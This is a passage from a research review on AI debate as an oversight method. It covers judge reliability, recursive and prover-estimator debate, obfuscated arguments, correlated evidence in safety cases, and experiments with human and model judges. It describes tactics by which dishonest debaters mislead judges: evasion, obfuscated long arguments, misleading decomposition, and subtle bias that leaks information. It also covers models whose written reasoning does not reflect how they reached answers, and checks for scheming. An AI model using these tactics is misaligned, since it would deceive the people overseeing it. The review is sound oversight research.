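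How much a flaw settles depends on how often correct answers contain one. Let *p* be the share of answers that are correct, and let *c* and *w* be the shares of correct and wrong answers in which a critic can find a genuine flaw of some kind. Once the judge has confirmed such a flaw, the chance that the answer is nevertheless correct is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{flaw}) = \frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)w}.$$

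A correct program has no failing input, so for that kind of flaw *c* is zero, and the result is also zero. For most flaws in research, *c* is well above zero, because a study with a small sample or a crude measure can still reach the right conclusion.

Finally, what counts as an error should not depend on the judge's taste. An input that makes a program fail counts against the program whoever is judging. But if a judge of research proposals likes theory and distrusts small experiments, a critic can win by appealing to those preferences, and training will reward it for learning them. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective "truth anchor", a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive or sycophantic arguments. Averaging more votes doesn't solve this, because if judges have different tastes, the average mostly reflects who was on the panel.

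The tasks in recent experiments have these features to different degrees, and research tasks vary too.

| Task | Is there one right verdict? | An objection that could settle it | What the judge needs to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest program | Yes, if the description is clear | An input that makes it fail | Ability to trace or run the program |
| Grid puzzle | Yes | A worked example that breaks the proposer's rule | The examples, which are in view |
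| Lean proof | Yes | A step that doesn't work | The proof-checking software |
| Mathematics, marked on the final answer | Yes | A proof that the answer is something else | Often, a fresh solution |
| A claim based on an experiment | Often, if the claim is precise | Test items that were in the training data | The data, and some judgement |
| Which experiment to run next | Sometimes | Proof that one option is impossible | Knowledge of all the options |

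### An invented debate about an experiment

In an invented example, a proposer reports that a new training method has cut a model's rate of deceptive answers from 30% to 12% on a 200-item test, or from 60 answers to 24. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, because 18 points is about four and a half standard errors with samples of this size. The critic raises four objections.

Its first objection is that there was no control run, meaning a copy of the model given the same amount of extra training without the new method. The judge can confirm this by reading the report. The objection matters because any extra training might have changed the model's answers. If the control's rate fell to 14%, only two points, or four test items, would be attributable to the new method, and a gap that small could easily be chance. If the control's rate stayed at 29%, the objection would fail.

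The missing control settles the debate if the judge has to decide whether the proposer has *shown* that the method works, because the answer is then no. It leaves open whether the method *does* work. A developer can therefore make some research questions more suitable for debate by asking how good the evidence is rather than whether the conclusion is true.

The critic then says that some test items leaked into the training data, so the model may have memorised how to answer them. The judge can check this by searching the data. Suppose it finds 50 of the 200 items there. Even if all 24 remaining deceptive answers come from the 150 clean items, the rate on those items is 16%. If the clean items also started at 30%, the method has still nearly halved the rate. The objection is correct, but it only weakens the result. It would be much more damaging if 190 items had leaked, because ten clean items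 show very little. Reworded copies are harder to check for, since somebody has to decide how similar an item must be to count as leaked.

The third objection is that the test does not measure the deception that matters. All 200 items are short questions, while the developer is worried about a model that hides its mistakes during a week of unattended work. The judge can confirm by counting that no item involves a long task. But careful researchers who agree on that count could still disagree about how well short answers predict behaviour over a week, because that takes judgement.

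Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example from a safety assessment. A judge has to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately altered model bears on whether the next agent is scheming, and a mistake could invalidate any assessment that cites the experiment. They say current oversight methods depend on one person being able to answer each such question clearly and correctly. How often this condition fails in alignment research is, in their view, an open question.

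Judges may also be slow to question a measure the proposer has chosen, just as the judges in Elasky and colleagues' puzzle debates often adopted the proposer's rule. They might carefully check the fall from 30% to 12% without asking what the percentages measure. A puzzle has worked examples that can expose a bad rule, but the proposer's report may contain nothing that would expose a bad test.

### Why the steering question is comparative

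The critic's last objection is that a different experiment would be more informative, one that gives the model long tasks with planted opportunities to hide a mistake. This is a question of research steering, and the critic can't answer it by finding flaws in the original experiment, because the best experiment anyone can do this year may have known flaws and a flawless one may not be worth the money.

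To choose between the proposed experiment and the critic's alternative, the judge has to estimate what each would reveal and what resources it would need. The alternative also needs scrutiny. If only the critic attacks, it can describe an attractive experiment in vague terms, leaving the judge to compare a real study that has visible defects with an imaginary one that has none. A fairer debate would have each side propose an experiment and attack the other's.

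Debate can settle some comparisons by showing that one option is impossible. In Irving and colleagues' holiday example, a passport that would not arrive in time would have ruled out Bali. A steering debate can end the same way if the alternative experiment requires a model that the laboratory cannot access. More often both options are possible, and the debaters disagree about how much each is worth.

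Comparing two answers does not seem to make the judge harder to fool either. When Kenton and colleagues tried to train on paired solutions, the attempt failed, and the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. This is only weak evidence about steering, because the experiment was preliminary, had no critic, and used problems that each had a right answer.

### Does failure on verifiable tasks predict failure on fuzzy ones?

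Arcadia Alignment starts with verifiable tasks because "if debate training can't deliver uplift here, it almost certainly won't on fuzzy ones". On this view, success on verifiable tasks is necessary but not sufficient for success on fuzzy ones. The reasoning is that fuzzy tasks have all the same difficulties, including a weak judge and debaters who bluff, with less to help overcome them.

The argument is convincing when the cause of a failure has little to do with the task. Bob learned to overwhelm a mathematics judge with long critiques because the judge was biased towards length. That bias is not specific to mathematics, and a judge who cannot check a research critique seems even more likely to be swayed by its length.

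Verifiable tasks can also have difficulties of their own. When mathematics is marked only on the final answer, a solution can reach the right number by bad reasoning, so a critic who finds a real mistake has not shown that the answer is wrong. In pilot debates, Elasky and colleagues found that illogical steps often led to correct answers. They suspected that the models had memorised the answers, so they collected olympiad problems from the previous few months, but models still reached correct answers through nonsensical steps. They conclude that the models, most obviously Qwen, were "laundering reasoning", which suggests that the written steps were not how the models had found the answers. They do not report how often this happened, and new problems can resemble old ones closely enough for memory to help.

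One published debate concerns the largest possible value of a ratio calculated from a sequence of numbers. The proposer assumed, with only a loose argument, that a sequence falling by equal steps gives the largest value, and it calculated the correct answer. The critic accepted the assumption and went on to the arithmetic. It could have correctly objected that the assumption was unproven, but a judge who rejected the answer for that reason would have been wrong according to the answer key. Elasky and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which the critic called a derivation "logically sound" but the final number was wrong.

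As Kenton and colleagues point out, a judge who has spotted a flaw may still have to solve the problem itself. Some invented numbers for the formula above show why. If 75% of answers are correct, and critics can find a genuine flaw in 30% of the correct solutions and 90% of the wrong ones, then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{flaw}) = \frac{0.75 \times 0.3}{0.75 \times 0.3 + 0.25 \times 0.9} = 0.5.$$

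The critic has found a real mistake, the judge has confirmed it, and the answer is still as likely to be right as wrong.

A debate about whether an experiment supports its conclusion does not have this problem. If the control run is missing, the experiment is weaker whether or not the conclusion happens to be true, and the judge doesn't have to discover the truth about the training method to say so. In this respect, part of a fuzzy task can suit debate better than final-answer mathematics does. (Elasky and colleagues propose marking mathematical solutions step by step with a rubric, which would make flaws in the reasoning count.)

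Marking mathematics problems only by their final answers probably makes debate look weaker than it is, but debate can still help on them. Debate training improved accuracy on Kenton and colleagues' problems, which they marked this way, and flawed reasoning is still evidence of a wrong answer.

Debate can also fail on a verifiable task for reasons that might not apply to research. In the experiment by Wells and colleagues, the stronger judge could already classify almost every answer, so the critic had little to add. On BigCodeBench, the tests were often wrong. The Lean judge lacked software that a developer could have given it. Arcadia Alignment's "almost certainly" is therefore too strong as a general rule. It fits best when the answer key is reliable, the judge needs help, and the critic raises an objection the judge can check. If debate fails even under those conditions, there is little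 reason to expect it to work on research proposals, where such objections are rarer.

### What success on verifiable tasks supports

Debate's success on verifiable tasks shows that a weak judge can sometimes give a useful reward to a stronger model, and that competition between the debaters need not destroy that reward. Neither was certain before the 2026 experiments. This success also gives some reason to expect debate to help with parts of research that have the same structure as the tasks tested, such as finding bugs in the analysis code, arithmetic mistakes, leaked test items and missing controls. Elasky and colleagues attribute their successes to critics who turned one large judgement into a smaller claim the judge could check, as with the lower bound in the tree-construction problem. Where a critic can do that for a research proposal, the same mechanism should be available.

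There is much less evidence about objections like the third in the invented debate, and even less about objections like the fourth. In the code, puzzle and mathematics experiments, the task fixed what counted as success, so nobody had to judge how relevant a test was. No critic had to argue that the proposer should have worked on a different problem.

Partial transfer could cause the same problem in training as relying on reviewers' approval. If judges reliably accept objections about controls and leaks but respond unpredictably to objections about relevance, proposers will learn to avoid only the first kind of fault, and their cleaner experiments may still measure the wrong kind of deception. Requiring critics to raise only checkable objections would have the same effect. Elasky and colleagues want to reward critics for checks that could prove them wrong, which makes sense for code, where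 almost everything that matters is checkable. For research, a developer would also need a way to reward good objections that the judge cannot check.

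## Can debate handle arguments that do not split cleanly into parts?

A judge can in principle use debate to evaluate very long arguments, if the judge can correctly assess the parts and small errors in many parts don't add up to a wrong conclusion. Computer scientists have proved several results of this kind. Research arguments often don't meet these conditions, because some parts remain matters of opinion and pieces of evidence that look separate may rest on the same assumption.

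### Splitting a claim until the judge can check it

In most debates in recent experiments, the outcome depended on one or two objections to an answer that the judge could read in full. A longer argument needs recursive debate. One debater splits its claim into smaller claims, and the opponent disputes one of them. The debaters repeat this with the disputed claim until they reach one small enough for the judge to check directly.

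*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical example of such a debate, about a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value on a particular input. The proposer defends the function by tracing it, and the critic disputes a line of the trace that calls a software library. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge now has to look up a version number and can ignore the rest of the code.

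Irving and colleagues used this idea in 2018 to prove that debate can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them would take an extremely long time. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a complicated board game of limited length. Alice moves first, and she and Bob take turns until the game ends and the judge applies the rules to see who won. If the first player can force a win, a perfect Alice wins whatever Bob does, and otherwise a perfect Bob can stop her. The judge therefore learns the answer from one game, even though there are too many possible games for anyone to check.

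Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove in *Debate is efficient with your time* that the judge doesn't have to read the whole exchange. In one of their constructions, one debater writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation, and the other points to a step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. For a computation with about a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to identify that step and 3 more to check it.

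These results assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never errs about the last small claim. They also assume that the small claims fully determine whether the large one is true, as the rules of a game determine who wins. Debates between AI models about research meet none of these assumptions.

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that training may never find a winning strategy, even when one exists. In their model, the debaters don't know the judge's standards and have to learn them from the verdicts. The researchers construct problems on which competing debaters cannot learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also think a superhuman AI's main advantage is more likely to be knowledge of the world that people lack than computing power,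 and the older proofs don't model an advantage in knowledge.

### Human debates about physics

In late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI tested debate with people in all the roles. *Writeup* describes their debates about tricky physics problems that need little calculation, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer and the other argued for a wrong one. The team wanted a format that gave honesty a clear, systematic advantage, so it aimed for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

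Early free-form debates didn't work reliably, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters were good at evading questions. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice's density varied. The opponent pretended not to understand and asked a question in return. Judges struggled to track which objections the debaters had answered.

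The team then made the debaters narrow the dispute to one claim at a time, which exposed a problem with ambiguity. An argument could be only 250 characters long, too short to define an unfamiliar concept precisely, so a dishonest debater could later claim to have meant whatever was convenient. The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater can question several isolated copies of the opponent, each taken from the moment when the opponent made the claim. If the opponent had no fixed meaning in mind, the copies give conflicting answers, which the debater can show to the judge. AI models are easy to copy, but people can only approximate this, for example by playing in pairs. Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in practice.

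Dishonest debaters also won by dividing the problem in a misleading way and then making claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack such a case than when they could present their own. The same tactic could work in research. For example, a safety assessment might include only sound studies of how a model behaves in conversation. None of its claims would be false, so a critic would have to dispute how it divided the problem.

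The physics questions were easier than research questions, partly because the team wanted ones with one clear right answer. The team also had trouble with a question about slinky springs, because videos showed what the spring does but none of the debaters or experimenters could find a compelling explanation. Barnes and colleagues didn't expect debate to work when a debater can say only that it has seen something happen, but much of the experience behind research judgements is of that kind.

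### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The next obstacle was an argument too big for either debater to understand. Under the rules, an argument stood unless the opponent could point to a flaw in it. A dishonest debater could therefore win with a very long argument that had a small mistake somewhere, even if the honest debater knew there had to be one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument.

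The standard example is a claim that some number is prime. Suppose Alice claims that 8,051 is prime, and splits this into claims that it has no factor between 2 and 9, none between 10 and 19, and so on up to its square root, which is just under 90. Bob soon finds that 8,051 is 83 × 97 and disputes the claim about the interval containing 83. But if the number is the product of two primes that are hundreds of digits long, no known method finds the factors in a reasonable time. A quick test can still show that the number is not prime, so both debaters know that one of Alice's intervals must contain a factor, but neither knows which. If she makes ten intervals in every round and Bob guesses, he has one chance in a million of picking the interval with the factor six times in a row.

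An obfuscated research argument might be a long case that a model is safe, in which no reviewer can find the faulty step even though the conclusion contradicts other good evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the problem arose naturally in Barnes's experiments, so it is not confined to number theory. One known solution is to make the proposer write out the entire argument in a form that people could check, including an answer to every plausible objection. For a program, this means fully documenting how and why every piece works, which gives up most of the efficiency of recursive debate.

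### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a game in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. He only has to be suitably uncertain about where it is. Alice, the prover, does the proposer's job of making and defending claims, while Bob, the estimator, replaces the critic. The game goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw from Bob's estimate agrees with her.
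2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The rules work out what Bob's new probabilities imply about the larger claim and compare this with his earlier estimate. If Alice named the right direction, she gains the difference. If she named the wrong one, she loses it. Bob gets the opposite.
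5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process from step 2.
6. When the claim is small enough, a human judge decides whether it is true, and this verdict settles Alice's bet on Bob's last estimate.

Suppose Alice has made ten subclaims and one is false, but neither player can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice bets that 90% is too low for the subclaim she picks, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Betting that 90% is too high also averages zero. Alice therefore gains nothing by obfuscating, whereas in ordinary recursive debate she would usually have won by doing so.

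Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, an honest Alice will get at least a minimum average payoff against any Bob if she knows the answers to all her subclaims and her argument is stable, as defined below. Second, for any dishonest Alice, there is some Bob with not too much more computing power than hers who keeps her average payoff low, whether or not her argument is stable.

"Not too much more" can still be a lot. The bound on Bob's size grows with 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round, so it includes a factor of 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob by a procedure that needs the true answers at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that nobody could actually run this procedure, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds a similar Bob.

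### Which arguments are stable?

An argument is stable if small chances of error in its parts cannot produce a large chance of error in its conclusion. Suppose each subclaim differs from the truth with a probability of at most *ε*, in whatever combination does the most damage. The argument is *ρ*-stable if, for every *ε*,

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\epsilon.$$

A low *ρ* is good. (An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the authors, Chen, Li and Xun, found the error and corrected it.)

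Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. The table shows how the idea applies to 99 studies and to an argument in which every step is necessary.

| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | Approximate *ρ* |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 studies support the claim | 17 of the 66 | 66/17 ≈ 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 studies support the claim | 1 of the 50 | 50 |
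| All ten steps must be right | 1 of the 10 | 10 |
| Both of two steps must be right | 1 of the 2 | 2 |

The last row shows that an argument can be fairly stable even if a single mistake would invalidate it, because there are only two places to check for one. Arguments become unstable when there are many places where one small mistake could occur.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect mathematical proofs to be unstable, and empirical science and legal arguments, which combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, to be stable. Many research claims resemble both. A conclusion may draw on dozens of measurements but also require that the code ran correctly, the data were clean, the control was fair and the test measured the right thing. A well-prepared Alice can make such an argument more stable by supporting each necessary step in several independent ways, much as a programmer writes overlapping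 tests so that no single test is essential. This takes more work, and some steps may have only one kind of evidence.

Research steering often involves arguments like the one with 50 studies out of 99. When the considerations for and against a direction are nearly balanced, a small error about any of them could change the decision. That matters little if the two directions are about equally good, but it matters more if they only look balanced because the debaters listed a similar number of points on each side.

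In prover-estimator debate, Alice loses if she can support a true claim only with an unstable argument. The protocol cannot distinguish an honest argument that is long and fragile from a dishonest one that looks the same, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because accepting both would be less safe. The obfuscated-argument problem therefore remains for decomposition in general. A research agent trained this way would learn to avoid conclusions it couldn't support with plenty of overlapping evidence, including some correct ones.

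### Checking an AI's social science

Li and Xun, who helped correct the theorem, have since worked with Chen and Brown-Cohen to design a simpler game for the same class of problems. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. Such a project involves many choices with several defensible options, and the instructions may not mention some requirements. For example, the agent shouldn't calculate results for hundreds of subgroups and then write about the most surprising one. Even an expert would find the finished paper and code hard to judge as a whole.

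Suppose the agent, Alice, has made a statistical assumption, and everyone agrees to accept it if most papers in the field are both correct and support it. Alice says which papers qualify. If she claims that 66 out of 99 do and the true number is below 50, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 26% chance of finding a false claim, without knowing which ones are false. If Alice claims only 50 out of 99, Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to error, and she loses at once.

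For other arguments, Bob gives each subclaim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more. He makes the total weight as small as possible, while ensuring that every set *B* of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a weight of at least 1:

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every such } B.$$

If *ρ* is above an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, her false subclaims have a total weight of at least 1 out of *ρ*, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/*ρ*. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so *ρ* is about 3.9, as in the table.

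The debaters then repeat this with the chosen subclaim. If the original answer is false, the probability that the debate reaches a false small claim after *d* levels, which the judge then rejects, is at least 1/*ρᵈ*. With three levels and 99 subclaims per claim, a full check would cover 970,299 small claims. If *ρ* is 4 at every level, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching Alice, and about 190 debates would catch her with 95% probability.

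The guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate because it applies to every question rather than to an average over many, and Bob can follow the same rule whatever Alice does. An honest Alice always wins if she can find a sufficiently stable argument and answer all its subclaims correctly. Li and colleagues also prove that if a protocol can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers, it cannot handle such arguments with substantially fewer human judgements.

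The proof assumes that everyone agrees on how the subclaims combine and that human judgement is correct at the lowest level. Neither is clear-cut in real social science. Social scientists could reasonably reject a rule that counts papers, because it treats a careful study and a careless one alike once a judge has called both correct. They could also disagree about whether a particular paper is correct. Debaters could split that question further, but someone would still have to judge the smallest parts.

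### An attempt to train the estimator and the prover

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) examines whether models can learn such games, in what it describes as the first full attempt to train models on prover-estimator debate. The experiments used small Llama models (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) and reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged the final claims.

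The models learned little from the training. The estimator's probabilities did not become steadily more accurate, and with the smallest model its accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover's rewards were negative or close to zero, and it hardly changed from its starting point. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

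Guan and Hou conclude that the incentives in the theory don't translate into something ordinary training can learn, and they argue that scale alone does not explain the failure. Their experiment is too limited to show that. They updated the prover only once every five rounds for up to 100 rounds, so the smallest model received at most about 20 updates. They also kept the debates shallow and did not measure obfuscation. In the abstract, they mention agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but a prover that has barely changed cannot have learned to exploit them much.

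Guan and Hou also departed from the protocol by training the estimator directly on labels from the larger models. In the original game, the estimator learns from its winnings and losses, which matters for fuzzy tasks because nobody has reliable labels for the subclaims. Guan and Hou say that their results do not refute prover-estimator debate. Still, the experiment suggests that in practice the prover must be able to split a claim sensibly, which the theory assumes.

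### When the parts remain matters of judgement

Even after a good split, experts may disagree on some subclaims, such as how relevant an experiment is. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting the argument is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole.

But an average improvement may not be enough, because debaters have some control over where the debate ends. Suppose an argument has a million possible end points and the judge would be right about 99.9% of them. A judge who checked end points at random would rarely make a mistake, but a dishonest Alice who knows the judge's blind spots can design her argument so that her false claims end among the 1,000 points where the judge is wrong. Choosing at random helps Bob when he doesn't know where the flaw is, but it doesn't help if Bob finds the flaw and the judge approves it.

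Mistaken verdicts can also do disproportionate damage in training. Lechner and colleagues construct problems on which the best learner makes *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but at least on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes if *k* verdicts are wrong. In ordinary learning from labels, *k* wrong labels add only about *k* mistakes, plus a smaller term. The constructed problems are worst cases, and real research questions may be less sensitive to wrong verdicts. But the result suggests that a mostly accurate judge will not always produce a mostly accurate model.

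### Ten studies with one shared assumption

Combining the parts can be as difficult as judging them. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming. All ten may assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. People who treat the papers as independent will then be far too confident that the model isn't scheming.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each of the ten studies has a 0.8 probability of being favourable if the model is safe and 0.4 if it is unsafe. Suppose also that the model is initially as likely to be safe as unsafe, and that all ten studies are favourable. If the studies are independent, each one doubles the odds that the model is safe, so the odds become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1 and the chance that it is unsafe is about 0.1%.

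Now suppose there is a 20% chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is false. In that case, each study comes out favourable with a probability of 0.8 whether or not the model is safe. The chance that the model is unsafe is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.4^{10} + 0.2 \times 0.8^{10}}{0.8^{10} + 0.8 \times 0.4^{10} + 0.2 \times 0.8^{10}} \approx 0.17.$$

This is about 170 times higher, although the ten results are the same. More studies of the same kind would hardly change it.

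| Favourable studies | Chance the model is unsafe, if the studies are independent | Chance with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 17% |

Testing the assumption would help much more. If a separate experiment reduced the chance that the assumption is false from 20% to 2%, the chance that the model is unsafe would fall to about 2%. Choosing to run that experiment is a research-steering decision, and someone who looked at the ten studies one at a time would have no reason to make it.

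A recursive debate could easily miss the problem. The claim that most of the ten studies are favourable is very stable, because five of them would have to be wrong to overturn it. Bob could examine any study and find its methods sound by the usual standards. A judge who knew that the shared assumption was false would find the problem by checking a single study, but a judge who also holds the assumption will approve all ten. The mistake is in the rule for combining the studies, which counts them as ten independent pieces of evidence.

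A critic can object to that rule if it knows what the studies have in common. Bowkis and colleagues expect some connections to be obvious, such as two papers that use the same technique, and others to remain unknown. AI agents with the same weights and training data may make the same mistakes as each other, as human reviewers can. Checking the studies in pairs can also miss a dependence among three or more. If someone tosses two fair coins, then the first result, the second result and whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two of them determine the third.

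Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this problem because Bob gives probabilities for combinations of subclaims, so he could say that all ten studies are likely to fail together. But somebody has to judge whether he is right, which may be the hardest judgement in the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their game lacks the explicit probabilistic structure of some other oversight proposals. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing a technique from safety engineering, in which analysts draw a network showing how pieces of evidence depend on each other. The network shows known connections but can't include those that nobody has thought of. Another option is to have an agent select a few key papers, which leaves fewer connections to model but requires trust in the agent's selection.

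### Correct verdicts that still influence the judge

Even if all these problems were solved and the judge always reached the right verdict, the debaters would still choose which true things to mention. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe. The debater can do so with evidence that also hints that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the correct verdict on the bridge, but may also form a view about maintenance that nobody debated.

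Holland and colleagues study this in a game in which Alice reports a probability for each step of a long computation, and Bob can stop the game and ask the judge to check a step. Alice also knows a hidden yes-or-no fact, and she nudges all her reports slightly up or down depending on the answer. They prove that nudges below a certain size barely affect her chance of winning against an honest Bob. But the information her reports reveal about the hidden fact accumulates. Until it levels off, it grows at least in proportion to *Δ*²*T*, where *Δ* is the size of the nudge and *T* is the number of steps. Larger nudges reveal more but make Alice more likely to lose.

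The safe nudges in this proof are tiny. Even for the least sensitive computations the proof covers, *Δ* has to be below 1/2,400, so *Δ*²*T* would reach 1 only after about six million steps. The proof also requires that no step is almost certain to turn out one way. An ordinary debate in words has far fewer steps, but each one gives a debater much more freedom than a small change in a probability does, so these figures are little help in estimating how strong the effect would be there.

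Holland and colleagues measure how much the transcript reveals about the hidden fact, not whether the judge notices or ends up with a false belief. Some of what a debater reveals this way could also be useful. The risk is greater in research steering, where a judge who settles one question often then decides a related one. A debater could correctly show that an experiment is flawed but draw all its examples from one line of research, leaving the judge less willing to fund that line.

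Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge a bias that persists over many steps, even if no single report is far enough off to justify a challenge. In their game, an honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time when her claim is true, while an Alice whose constant bias is large enough for the new check to detect wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more work, and the guarantee covers only this way of passing on information. To apply the same check to a debate in words, somebody would need to know what an unbiased choice of examples looks like.

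## What has been found when debate and critique are tried on fuzzy tasks?

There appears to be no published controlled test of whether debate helps a judge tell good research proposals from bad ones. Kenton and colleagues name fuzzy tasks as future work, and Elasky and colleagues single out experiments and research plans as the hard case, but neither team tested them. The nearest experiments cover summaries, disputed facts and, in one case, research ideas that a panel of models compared with published papers. They suggest that an opponent helps human judges, but the results for model judges are mixed. A more basic problem is that experts' ratings of a proposal are a poor guide to how the research turns out.

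### Critiques of summaries and conversations

Early work on critique used tasks that people can already judge fairly well. At OpenAI, Saunders and colleagues (2022) found that critiques written by a model helped people notice flaws in summaries. McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that such critiques also helped people notice bugs in code, although the critiques included some bugs that didn't exist.

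Later systems had models argue with each other about the quality of a piece of writing. The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) describes two of them. In ChatEval, a team of models debates how good an answer is, and the team's ratings correlated with human ratings roughly 10–16% better than a single model's. The other, DEBATE, adds a devil's advocate, and it beat earlier single-model graders at rating summaries and dialogue.

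These tasks are fuzzy but easy to supervise, so agreement with people is a sensible standard for them. It would be a poor standard for research questions on which people share a misconception.

### Disputed claims with known answers

Experiments on disputed facts address the problem of biased judges more directly. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. The judges assessed whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. They answered once before and once after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. The judges could question the AI advisers, which had reference sources to cite.

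Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 sessions, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. For judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was under five points and could have been due to chance. Consultancy was a weak baseline because the experimenters assigned the consultant a side at random.

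Debate helped the mainstream judges almost entirely by making those who began with the right answer more likely to keep it. The published rates imply that 87% of these judges still had the right answer after a debate, compared with 64% after a consultancy. Judges who began with the wrong answer corrected it about equally often in both formats (43% after a debate and 42% after a consultancy).

Judges' confidence was also more accurate after debates than after consultancies. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy. Always stating 50% confidence would score 0.25, so judges did only a little better than that even after debates, and clearly worse after consultancies.

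*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro and colleagues, repeats the comparison on subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The 507 participants were in five groups, and each person judged only one case, so an earlier debate could not affect their judgment.

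People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The rise with debate is statistically significant, but the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, so part of its rise may be due to a starting score that was low by chance. At the end, 53 of 92 judges were correct in the debate group and 39 of 80 in the consultancy group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The debate group's final score was also not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

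Several judges did better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined people's answers in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having the judges discuss the debate with each other didn't help. Judges who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges, but only 28% of the judgements met that threshold.

Model judges are more relevant to training, because a developer who trains models through debate will normally use a model as the judge. Their results were much less consistent:

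| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% (significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% (significant) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% (significant) |

Most of these models already knew most of the answers, so the experiment is a better test of whether debate can change a well-informed judge's mind than of whether it can help an ignorant one. To make the models less well informed, the researchers also instructed some of them to hold a false belief about the general topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then did slightly worse after debates (13% right before and 8% after), while Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. Neither judge came close to recovering from the false belief, though a model told to believe something may behave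 differently from one that is sincerely mistaken.

When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18% of the time. In panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models, judges in the minority were more likely to move towards the truth than away from it (28% against 11%). This supports using judges from several model families.

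Both experiments needed claims with known answers to score the judges. People disagree about such claims, often strongly, but they are not fuzzy in the way that questions about steering research are. A debater can cite a study that measured how well cloth masks work, but no study can show which of two untried research directions will turn out better.

### Persuasion with and without an opponent

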